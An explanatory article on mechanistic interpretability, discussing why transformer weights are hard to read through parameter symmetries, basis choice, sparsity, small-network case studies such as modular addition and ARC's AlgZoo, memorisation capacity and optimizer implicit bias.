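# Why the Weights of Neural Networks Are Hard to Read: Size, Density and Sparsity

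## What would it take to read a network's weights?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. Each weight gives the strength of one connection inside the network. Training starts from random values and adjusts all the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can have hundreds of billions of weights.

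A network's weights and layout together determine what it will do on any input, and anyone who has the file can print out every weight. Neuroscientists have nothing comparable. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) points out that a map of a brain's wiring shows only which connections exist, whereas the weights of an artificial network also give the connections' strengths. Yet printing out the weights explains almost nothing about how the network works. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms.

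### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, whose coordinates are called residual channels. A small model has hundreds of these channels, and a large one has tens of thousands. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each of which computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the blocks so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this picture. A last matrix turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

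Attention blocks alternate with MLP blocks. Each attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between tokens. A head computes a "query" at one position and compares it with "keys" at that position and earlier ones. The more closely a key matches the query, the more of the "value" at the key's position the head copies to the query's position. Each head has separate weight matrices for its queries, keys, values and output.

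An MLP block (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it adds this to the stream:

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the residual vector, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of learned constants called biases. The function σ acts on each number separately. In the original transformer it is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each output of σ is the activation of one neuron. A neuron thus consists of a row of W₁ (its input weights), the function σ, and a column of W₂ (its output weights). The row and the column each have one weight per channel. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has channels, so a model with 1,000 channels would have 4,000 neurons and 8 million weights in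 each block. In an ordinary trained network, almost none of the weights are exactly zero, which makes the network dense.

### Weights as a program

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program, its architecture to the machine that runs the program, and its activations to the program's memory. The comparison is appealing because code has a finite length, so a programmer who understands it does not have to try the astronomically many possible inputs one by one.

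The Anthropic research note *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* spells out the standard for reading a network's weights. The description of the computation must not depend on context, so a weight must give the direct effect of one unit on another wherever the two appear. Suppose one unit were active exactly when the text is French, and another raised the score of the word "le". We could then read a large positive weight from the first to the second as a rule that French text directly raises the score of "le". The rule would hold for every text, including those nobody has tried, which is much more than explaining why a model gave one particular answer.

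The line is readable only because both ends have a known meaning. Olah's example is y = x + 5, which means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are. Transformers are harder to read because each stored MLP weight joins a neuron to a residual channel, not to another neuron. A neuron in one block therefore influences a neuron in a later block through all the channels at once. To find the direct, linear part of that influence, one multiplies the first neuron's output weights by the second neuron's input weights, channel by channel, and adds up the products. Elhage and colleagues call the result a virtual weight.

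Multiplying weights through several layers can mislead when there are further nonlinear steps in between. Voss and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds to boundaries between fine texture and smooth surface, whichever side the texture is on. Texture detectors two layers earlier excite this neuron in some arrangements and inhibit it in others. The two effects cancel in the multiplied-out weights, so the detectors and the neuron appear unconnected.

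### Why a single weight has no fixed meaning

A ReLU neuron with input weights 1 and −2 and output weight 4 computes 3 − 2 = 1 on the input (3, 1). ReLU leaves the 1 unchanged, so the neuron contributes 4 to the output. If we double the input weights to 2 and −4 and halve the output weight to 2, the activation becomes 2 and the contribution is still 4. The contribution stays the same for every other input too, provided that any bias is also doubled, because ReLU of twice a number is twice ReLU of the number. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), collects many such changes that preserve a network's function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, also leaves the output unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) describes the redundancy of a layer with d neurons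 as d free scale factors and d! orderings. A layer of 4,000 neurons has 4,000! orderings, a number with more than 12,000 digits.

How much of this freedom exists depends on the architecture. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) worked out where the rescaling is exact in a transformer. It fails for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, but works for one pair of matrices in SwiGLU, the gated MLP used in Meta's Llama 3 and other newer models, and for the query and key matrices of an attention head. Attention also allows much more than rescaling. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula for a basic attention head, one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the key matrix. The individual entries of either matrix can therefore vary widely while their product, which is all the head uses, stays the same.

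A network can also contain weights that do nothing. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes how to insert neurons with arbitrary input weights and output weights of zero, or to split a neuron into two copies that each carry half its output. Studying an inserted neuron's input weights would not help a reader understand what the network computes.

Kim's experiments show that the size of a weight can still affect further training when it doesn't affect the network's function. Kim took a partly trained language model of 123.8 million parameters, rescaled its matrix pairs and resumed training. The model's error barely changed at the restart, but by the end its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 3.78 higher than an unedited control's. The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, had taken steps of the wrong relative size. Weights therefore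 contain information about how training went and how it could continue that has no bearing on what the network now computes.

None of this is enough to make a network unreadable. Ordinary programs can also be rewritten without changing what they do, since a programmer can rename variables or swap lines that don't depend on each other. A convention can also remove the freedom of scale. Kim's convention gives the two matrices of each pair equal overall size, which picks out a single version from the whole family. But the freedom does prevent us from reading a weight by itself, as in "this one is 0.8, so the connection is strong".

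### Zeros depend on the basis

The residual stream allows a more troublesome change, a rotation of its coordinates that makes each channel a blend of all the old ones. If every matrix that takes input from the stream or adds to it is counter-rotated, the model behaves exactly as before, but nearly every stored number is different. *SliceGPT* (2024) states this as a theorem for any rotation. The theorem applies directly to models that standardise the stream with RMSNorm. The older LayerNorm subtracts the average over channels, which singles out one direction, so models that use it must first be rewritten in an equivalent form, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The rotation does not change the virtual weights between neurons, because it cancels when the matrices are multiplied.

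A rotation can create zeros or destroy them. Consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and this matrix of weights:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 2 | 1 |
| y₂ | 1 | 2 |

The matrix has no zeros, so each output depends on both inputs. Adding the two rows gives y₁ + y₂ = 3(x₁ + x₂), and subtracting them gives y₁ − y₂ = x₁ − x₂. In the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the matrix is therefore diagonal, with entries 3 and 1 and zeros elsewhere. Described this way, the layer is two separate channels, one that triples its input and one that passes it on unchanged. Such a choice of directions is called a basis, and whether a matrix is dense or sparse depends on both the matrix and the basis.

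The singular value decomposition makes any single matrix diagonal if we can choose its input and output directions separately, so zeros obtained that way prove little. All the blocks share one residual stream, so a useful basis has to simplify many matrices at the same time, and nothing guarantees that one exists. We cannot rotate the neuron basis at all, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3, while ReLU(3 − 2) is 1. Barez and colleagues therefore call the neuron directions a privileged basis and the residual stream directions a non-privileged one.

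Real models depart somewhat from the theory, in that individual residual channels are more special than random directions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes this to Adam, a widely used optimizer that normalises the updates for each coordinate separately. Such a side effect of training gives no particular reason to expect each channel to represent one concept.

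### What "sparse" can mean

Leo Gao, who worked on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues), distinguished weight sparsity, activation sparsity and circuit sparsity in an online comment. Weight sparsity means most weights are zero, activation sparsity means each unit is active only occasionally, and circuit sparsity means most units have no connection to most others.

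A network can have sparse activations without sparse weights, or the reverse. Only one neuron in a hundred might be active on any given token while every neuron has a non-zero weight to every channel. A neuron with just three input weights might also be active on every token. Gao notes that weight sparsity does bring circuit sparsity if we treat the neurons and residual channels themselves as the meaningful units. The condition matters because, in the reverse of the two-by-two example, a layer with only two weights, both on the diagonal, connects every input unit to every output unit once the meaningful units are sums and differences of its channels.

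Mixture-of-experts models, which engineers commonly call sparse, are sparse only in their activations. They replace a single MLP block with many, called experts, and a small learned router picks a few of them for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts, four of which process each token. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) defines the "activation sparsity" of such a layer as the total number of MLP parameters divided by the number in use, which gives 32 in this example. But each expert is a standard two-layer MLP (*Toward Structural Multimodal Representations*, 2026), and ordinary training leaves its matrices as full of non-zero numbers as any others. Someone reading the layer would face 128 dense blocks instead of one. Engineers also call models without experts "dense", so "non-expert models" is a less confusing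 name for them.

### Looking for better units

If a weight gets its meaning from the units it connects, reading it requires units that are themselves meaningful. Many neurons are poor candidates because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents and uses. A feature is often represented as a direction in the space of activations. Olah admits that features are surprisingly hard to define in a satisfying way. A definition should include "car" but exclude "car or cat", though both are functions of the image. One definition Olah suggests is that features are the properties that would each have their own neuron if the network had enough neurons.

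The commonest tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector h of, say, 1,000 numbers into a much longer list z of perhaps 8,000, and its decoder rebuilds h as a sum of 8,000 fixed directions, each multiplied by its entry in z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D(z) is the rebuilt vector and ‖z‖₁ the sum of the absolute values in z. The first term penalises errors of reconstruction. The second pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets the balance. (Counting the non-zero entries would be more direct, but a count gives gradient descent no slope to follow.) Researchers then collect the texts on which each entry is largest and try to name what they have in common.

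A transcoder has the same shape as an autoencoder but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP block and learns to produce the block's output, so it replaces a computation, whereas an autoencoder only re-describes a state. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* uses transcoders because an autoencoder's features are typically mixtures of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing one feature to the next through an MLP block involves nearly all of the block's neurons. Transcoders trained on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters did at least as well as autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and ease of interpretation.

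Both tools yield approximations, and the error can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, with an autoencoder of 16 million features inserted into it, predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also object that the network's mechanisms are in its weights and act on the directions in activation space.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for why weights are hard to read is that there are so many of them. Voss and colleagues mostly examined the largest weights because going through the many small ones was impractical, and they did not know how much they missed as a result. Olah sees size as less of an obstacle, since people have often come to understand compiled operating systems, which are also very large. If size is the problem, small networks should be easy to read.

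Density may make weights hard to read regardless of a network's size. When every unit connects to every other, a reader can't rule out any connection in advance. A network of the same size with few connections might be easy to read. Gao and colleagues built weight-sparse transformers in the hope that having fewer connections would make them easier to understand.

Dense weights may also be only a symptom. Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions (superposition), which forces features to overlap, and the overlap produces connections that serve no purpose. If so, forcing weights to zero doesn't address the cause, and the remedy is to find the right features and discard the accidental connections between them.

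Finally, what the network has learned may itself be complicated, in which case an accurate description would be long in any basis and with any number of zero weights. Olah expects reverse-engineering a network to be at least as difficult as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but experiments can help distinguish them, because shrinking a network, deleting its weights and changing its basis each remove one suspected cause while leaving others in place.

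## Is the number of weights the obstacle?

A person reading one weight per second would need about 31,700 years to read a trillion weights. Even a model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, would take about 254 years.

Computers can take over much of this work. A million copies of a program, each handling one weight per second, would process a trillion weights in under twelve days, and language models can already draft descriptions of single weights. But a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 76,000 years to read a trillion ten-word descriptions. Better units don't necessarily reduce the number of descriptions either, since the tiny language model in Anthropic's note on interference weights has 331 million virtual weights. Automation removes the limit only if someone can condense the descriptions, or if a machine can use them without a person reading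 them all.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. By this definition, an explanation that people can use only through a machine could count as success, even if nobody can hold all of it in mind. It still has to work, and small networks are a good place to test whether people can produce a working explanation when reading time is not the problem.

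### A network that adds by rotating

Modular addition is addition that starts again after reaching a fixed number, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 plus 3 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer does modular addition with 113 in place of 12. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It has one attention block with four heads, one MLP block with 512 neurons, and a residual stream of 128 channels, for a total of about 227,000 weights. Reading them at one per second would take about two and a half days.

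The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but failed on most of the others. It started to get nearly all the remaining pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. This delayed jump is known as grokking.

1. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, places each number on a circle. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding 1 to a always turns the point by the same angle, and adding 113 brings it back to where it started, so the circle takes care of the remainder.
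2. The attention and MLP blocks combine the two points into one that stands for the sum. They do this through the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which is equal to cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With a = 100 and b = 20, the right answer is 7, and a + b − c is then 113, a whole number of turns.

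With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, but at k = 35 the same answer scores −0.990. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores high on all of them.

The researchers found this algorithm after they plotted the activations of neurons and attention heads against a and b and saw surprisingly regular, repeating waves. They then applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the embedding matrix. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and the later parts of the network used five of those. A Fourier transform is a change of basis, so this dense matrix becomes sparse when written in the right directions, and finding those directions was the hard part. Sharkey and colleagues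 give this algorithm as an example of a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect, on a task that a person might do with simple carrying.

To test whether the network uses these waves, Nanda and colleagues multiplied the MLP block's output matrix by the network's final matrix, which gives the direct effect of every neuron on every answer. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced this product with an error below 0.55% of its size. Along those directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' combined activations. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

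The researchers then altered the network to see how its performance changed. Replacing the activations of those 433 neurons with the formula's values raised the loss, the error that training minimises, by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network perform much worse, while keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with different frequencies.

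This is among the most thorough readings of a trained network, and it shows that 227,000 dense weights need not be a barrier. But the work was slow, and Nanda and colleagues write that it took "significant amounts of manual effort" for one small network on one task. They add that larger models seem to require automated methods.

### What the neurons were doing

Nanda and colleagues had described the MLP block's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Nearly two years later, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this step for a related family of networks, which add modulo 59 and always attend equally to both numbers.

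These networks use a variant called the pizza algorithm. Attention averages the two points on the circle, which gives a midpoint at the angle k(a + b)/2. (Here k includes the factor 2π/59.) The MLP block then has to double that angle. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own offset φ in its input weights and almost exactly 2φ in its output weights. They recognised the sum over neurons as an approximation to an integral, taken over all offsets from −π to π:

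∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is the score the network needs. Each neuron supplies one of the rectangles that together approximate the area under the curve. In the network studied most closely, the total was off by only 3% to 5%.

On this account, a neuron's weights mean little by themselves, since they only set the position and size of one rectangle. Extra neurons would make the rectangles thinner and the approximation better, but the same explanation would still apply. A network can therefore have more weights without needing a longer explanation, provided that the added weights do the same kind of job as the existing ones.

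The real networks did not fit the formula exactly. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starts, and the input and output frequencies matched for every neuron in 100 of them. The pizza formula also explained less of the variance in the output scores (86%) than the original formula of Nanda and colleagues (98%), even though the networks were supposed to be using the pizza method. The difference came from a much weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. The pizza method works badly when the midpoint falls close to the centre of the circle, and the second wave, which could be mistaken for noise, makes up for that.

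Networks trained on modular addition also don't all use the same algorithm, so someone who has understood one still has to check the next. According to a summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, some use procedures more complicated than the two above. Recent theory partly explains why. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows how the random starting weights determine which frequencies a two-layer network ends up with. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single neuron trained on the task need not end up with a single frequency.

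### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing whether an explanation of a network is complete by turning it into a mathematical proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. It scores the proof on length, measured by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it, and on tightness, the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy. A good explanation should allow a proof that is both short and tight. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the test applies to any explanation of a mechanism, however researchers arrived at it.

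They tried this on 151 transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head, no MLP block and about 8,300 weights. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to into the output.

Without any explanation, the only way to prove the accuracy is to run the network on all 16.8 million possible lists. An explanation allows shortcuts. For example, if the network's three paths from input to output act separately and the order of the numbers hardly matters, it is enough to check lists with at most three different numbers in them, because success on those guarantees success on the mixed ones. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies. A few of the results, averaged over the 151 networks, show the pattern:

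| Proof | Operations (roughly) | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group, at their worst | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick for adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first shortcut made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points, which is strong evidence that the explanation captures something real. Later shortcuts lowered it far more. Among proofs of similar length, networks that fitted the explanation more closely had better guarantees, so the score seems to track how faithful the explanation is.

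The main obstacle to shorter proofs was noise in the weights. When Gross and colleagues multiplied together the matrices that determine how much attention each number gives to every other, they found one simple pattern, "attend more to larger numbers", that was about 620 times as strong as the next. But multiplying the matrices takes a lot of computation, and a short proof has to avoid it by replacing each matrix with a simple version plus a small error. Without knowing how the errors combine, a proof has to allow for the worst case. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The researchers suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable explanation of why such errors fail to build up.

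Yip and colleagues found a similar gap. Their networks' numerical integration was off by 3% to 5%, but the best error bound they could prove without running every input was 48% to 70%.

A worst-case proof is a much stricter test than most people would apply. Programmers rely on software every day without proving it correct, and Gross and colleagues themselves suggest that arguments about typical cases might avoid the problem. Still, the difficulty they found has little to do with the number of weights. Their network has 8,300 weights, which would take a little over two hours to read at one per second. They knew what the network did, but had trouble showing with little computation that the rest of its weights did nothing important.

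### A network of 432 weights

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of even smaller trained networks, as a challenge to the field. These networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights. The ones ARC studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step.

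The version for lists of two numbers has 10 weights, and ARC understands it fully. The researchers deduced from the signs and sizes of its weights that it should fail about once in 13,000 lists, which is close to its measured error rate. They believe they more or less understand a version for lists of three, which has 32 weights. The next one they worked on seriously takes lists of ten, has 16 neurons and 432 weights, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has not managed to explain it, although someone could read all its weights in about seven minutes.

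The researchers could explain what five of the 16 neurons do. These five have strong connections to only a few others. One stores the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest, and another stores how far the latest number raised that maximum. Most of the other eleven neurons are more densely connected, and small errors in the approximate description of one neuron matter more as the analysis moves to the complicated ones. Checking every case separately works for the smallest networks but not for this one, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps.

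People can explain a network with 227,000 weights but not one with 432, partly because the standards differ. ARC asks for an estimate of the smaller network's accuracy deduced from its weights, and nobody has claimed that for the larger network, which does modular addition. The tasks also differ. Modular addition has a neat solution in which hundreds of neurons do variations of the same thing, whereas the 16 neurons of the smaller network seem to do many different things.

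ARC also built a network for the same task by hand. It has 22 neurons, which would make 726 weights in the same architecture, and it is right 99% of the time. People understand this network because they designed it, but they don't understand the smaller trained one, so small size doesn't make a trained network readable.

### Are the parts of larger networks harder to read?

Size could still matter if growth made each part of a network harder to understand. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand of them may widen with scale. Some people once hoped for the opposite, because a larger network has more units and so could give each feature a unit of its own.

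*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether a network's size affects how well people can interpret its units. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each of nine image-recognition networks, which ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 answers. For each answer, a worker saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

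Raters scored about 80% for nearly every model when the examples were natural photographs. Neither more weights nor more training images raised the scores, although the training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. Raters did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old by then. The scores overstate how easy all nine models are to interpret, because the new images activated the unit either very strongly or hardly at all. Scores fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme images.

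In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) later replaced the raters with an automatic measure and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. More accurate models tended to have less readable units. In language models, researchers have found that the number of neurons needed to account for a single token grows with the size of the model.

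The human study covers only a thirteenfold range of sizes, and it examines what activates a unit, not what its weights do. Within those limits, it suggests that a unit in a larger network is about as readable as one in a smaller network, and that the larger network just has more units. The automatic measure complicates this, but accuracy is not the same as size, and better models may have learned subtler features.

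### When the content itself is long

The strongest argument that the obstacle is unavoidable is based on what the network has learned. Suppose that a network has memorised the results of 1,000 coin flips. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences but only 2⁹⁰⁰ descriptions that are 900 bits long, which is too few to give each sequence its own description. A complete description of the network therefore needs about 1,000 bits, whatever basis or method we use.

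Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a transformer can store. They trained GPT-style models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns, so a model can only memorise them. A memorised string can be encoded in fewer bits with the model's help, and the researchers counted the bits saved as the amount stored. As they enlarged the training set, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing the weights at 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

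At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If it were full of arbitrary facts, a complete description would have to be at least that long. The weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so even the shortest complete description would be almost a quarter as long as the file. A description in English would be longer, because English prose carries only about one bit of information per character. It would run to nearly 29 billion characters, or about 58,000 books of half a million characters each. Reading them without a break would take about 37 years, which is too long for one person but much less than the 254 years needed to look at every weight.

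The figure is a ceiling for a particular set-up, and real models may be far below it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight from a similar test that used random labels and a different family of transformers. This would lower the minimum for 8 billion weights to roughly 0.8 gigabytes. Ordinary text also has patterns, and Morris and colleagues found that models trained on it memorise until they are full, then begin to replace memorised details with general patterns that apply to many texts. It is still unknown how much of an actual chatbot consists of arbitrary facts and how much consists of rules that can be described more briefly.

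A network trained on modular addition allows a cleaner comparison, because what it has learned changes during training while its number of weights stays the same. Early in training, it has memorised 3,831 answers, and a description has to list them, which takes about 26,000 bits. By the end, it has learned a rule that can be stated in a few lines of trigonometry. Nanda and colleagues also found that the concentration of the weights on a few frequencies rose sharply as the network lost its memorised answers. Nobody tried to read the memorising network in the same detail, so the claim that it is harder to read is partly an inference. But the change in what the network had learned evidently made it much easier to read.

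### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Some abilities that look like general skills have no short description. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch, Mueller and Belinkov, 2024) examined how language models solve short arithmetic problems, and found a method between a proper algorithm and memorised answers. Much of the computation happens in a small set of MLP neurons. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern in the problem, for instance that one of the numbers lies within a certain range, and raises the scores of the answers that fit the pattern. Many answers fit any one pattern, but when several neurons act together, the right answer usually gets the highest score. This combined effect explained most of the models' accuracy.

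Later work found a similar division of labour in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path through the model approximates the sum, another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the two results combine to give 95.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes three mid-sized models as working more like the modular-addition network. In its account, the models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape that combines position along a line with position on several circles, and add by rotating these points. This account may be compatible with the list of rules. A neuron that responds to one stretch of the helix would look like a detector for a range of numbers, and one that responds to an angle would look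 like a detector for a last digit. Researchers haven't settled how much of the list could be reduced to one formula in this way.

If the rules a model uses for arithmetic can't be reduced to a simpler set, then the description of its arithmetic is longer than the task requires. A programmer can write exact addition in a few lines, while the model's version is a collection of overlapping rules with exceptions and errors. The same could be true of grammar, or of judgements about what a user wants, but no one has a short program for these to compare with the model's version.

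### Reading a long description in pieces

A long description can still be readable. A telephone directory is almost pure memorised content, and nobody can shorten it much, but anyone can look up a number without reading the rest. Hardly anyone has read a whole operating system, but a programmer can open one file and work out what a function does, because its effects on the rest of the program pass through a few known points. Similarly, each rule in Nikankin and colleagues' account of arithmetic is easy to state, even if the full list is long.

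The argument from storage therefore sets a minimum length for a complete description, but not for the part that answers a particular question. Someone who wanted to know what a model has stored about one city would need only the weights that matter for that city, if there were a way to find them and be sure the others could be ignored. Measurements of capacity do not show whether this is possible, because the same number of bits could be stored in separate entries or spread over every weight in a layer.

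The small networks suggest that isolating a part is often the hardest step. Gross and colleagues could describe their network's attention with a one-sentence rule, but they had no way to rule out effects from the leftover weights without heavy computation. In ARC's network of 432 weights, people could read the neurons with few strong connections but got stuck where the connections were dense.

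## Does training prefer dense solutions?

People trying to understand ARC's network of 432 weights got stuck where the connections were dense. The task may need all those connections, or some may be unnecessary and remain because nothing in training penalized them.

A network usually has many settings of its weights that fit the training data equally well. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might be trained on a single example in which the inputs 2 and 1 should produce the output 1. Any pair with 2a + b = 1 fits perfectly, including (0.4, 0.2), (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −19). Only two of the infinitely many solutions contain a zero, so a training method that doesn't favor zeros will almost never reach either of them. Researchers call a method's tendency to reach some solutions over others its implicit bias, which is unrelated to the constants called biases.

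Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Here a affects the output twice as much as b, so if both start at zero, a grows twice as fast until 2a + b reaches 1, at (0.4, 0.2). This solution has the smallest sum of squares, 0.2, compared with 0.25 for (0.5, 0). The solution (0.5, 0) has the smallest sum of absolute values, 0.5, compared with 0.6 for (0.4, 0.2).

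Starting from (0.5, 0), raising b to 0.01 allows a to fall to 0.495. This lowers the sum of squares, because the square of a falls by about 0.005 while the square of b rises by only 0.0001. Minimizing the sum of squares therefore favors using both weights. The same change raises the sum of absolute values, because b gains 0.01 and a loses only 0.005.

Most developers train transformers with Adam or AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. AdamW also gradually shrinks the weights. *HORST* (Jacobs, Jain and Burkholz, 2026) describes Adam as closely related to sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to determine whether each weight goes up or down. In the example, sign descent raises a and b equally until both are ⅓. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, would reach the sparse solution, but changing one weight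 per step is far too slow for a large network.

| Method, starting from zero | Solution | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.4, 0.2) | **0.20** | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Sign descent | (⅓, ⅓) | 0.22 | 0.67 | **0.33** |
| Coordinate descent | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | **0.50** | 0.50 |

Each method minimises a different measure of size, shown in bold. The one most like Adam gives the most even weights of the three.

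Jacobs and colleagues argue that this is why transformers lose more accuracy than convolutional networks, an older design for images, when engineers remove many of their weights. They found that weights were more spread out in an image transformer trained with AdamW than in a convolutional network trained with a form of gradient descent. The two networks also differ in architecture, so the difference may not be due to the optimizer. Changing only the optimizer is a better test. When they combined AdamW with a step that favours a small sum of the weights' absolute values, sparse transformers performed better at every level of sparsity they tried, with the largest gains where the most weights were zero.

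### When gradient descent favours sparsity

Gradient descent can also lead to nearly sparse solutions if the network is built differently. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) studies diagonal linear networks, in which each hidden unit connects to only one input. The effective weight on each input is p² − q², where p and q are adjusted during training. Every p and q starts at the same value α, so every effective weight starts at zero.

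The squares change the speed of learning. The gradient for p contains a factor of 2p, so p grows in proportion to its current size, like money earning compound interest. In the example, the p for a grows at twice the percentage rate of the p for b. If both start small, they have to grow for a long time before the output reaches 1, and by then a is much larger than b. If they start large, neither has to grow much relative to its starting size, and the result is close to that of ordinary gradient descent.

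Woodworth and colleagues proved an exact formula for where training ends, assuming infinitely small steps. For 2a + b = 1 it gives:

| Starting scale α | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.199 |
| 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.067 |
| 0.01 | 0.496 | 0.007 |
| 0.001 | 0.4996 | 0.0007 |

The second weight shrinks along with the starting scale but never reaches exactly zero.

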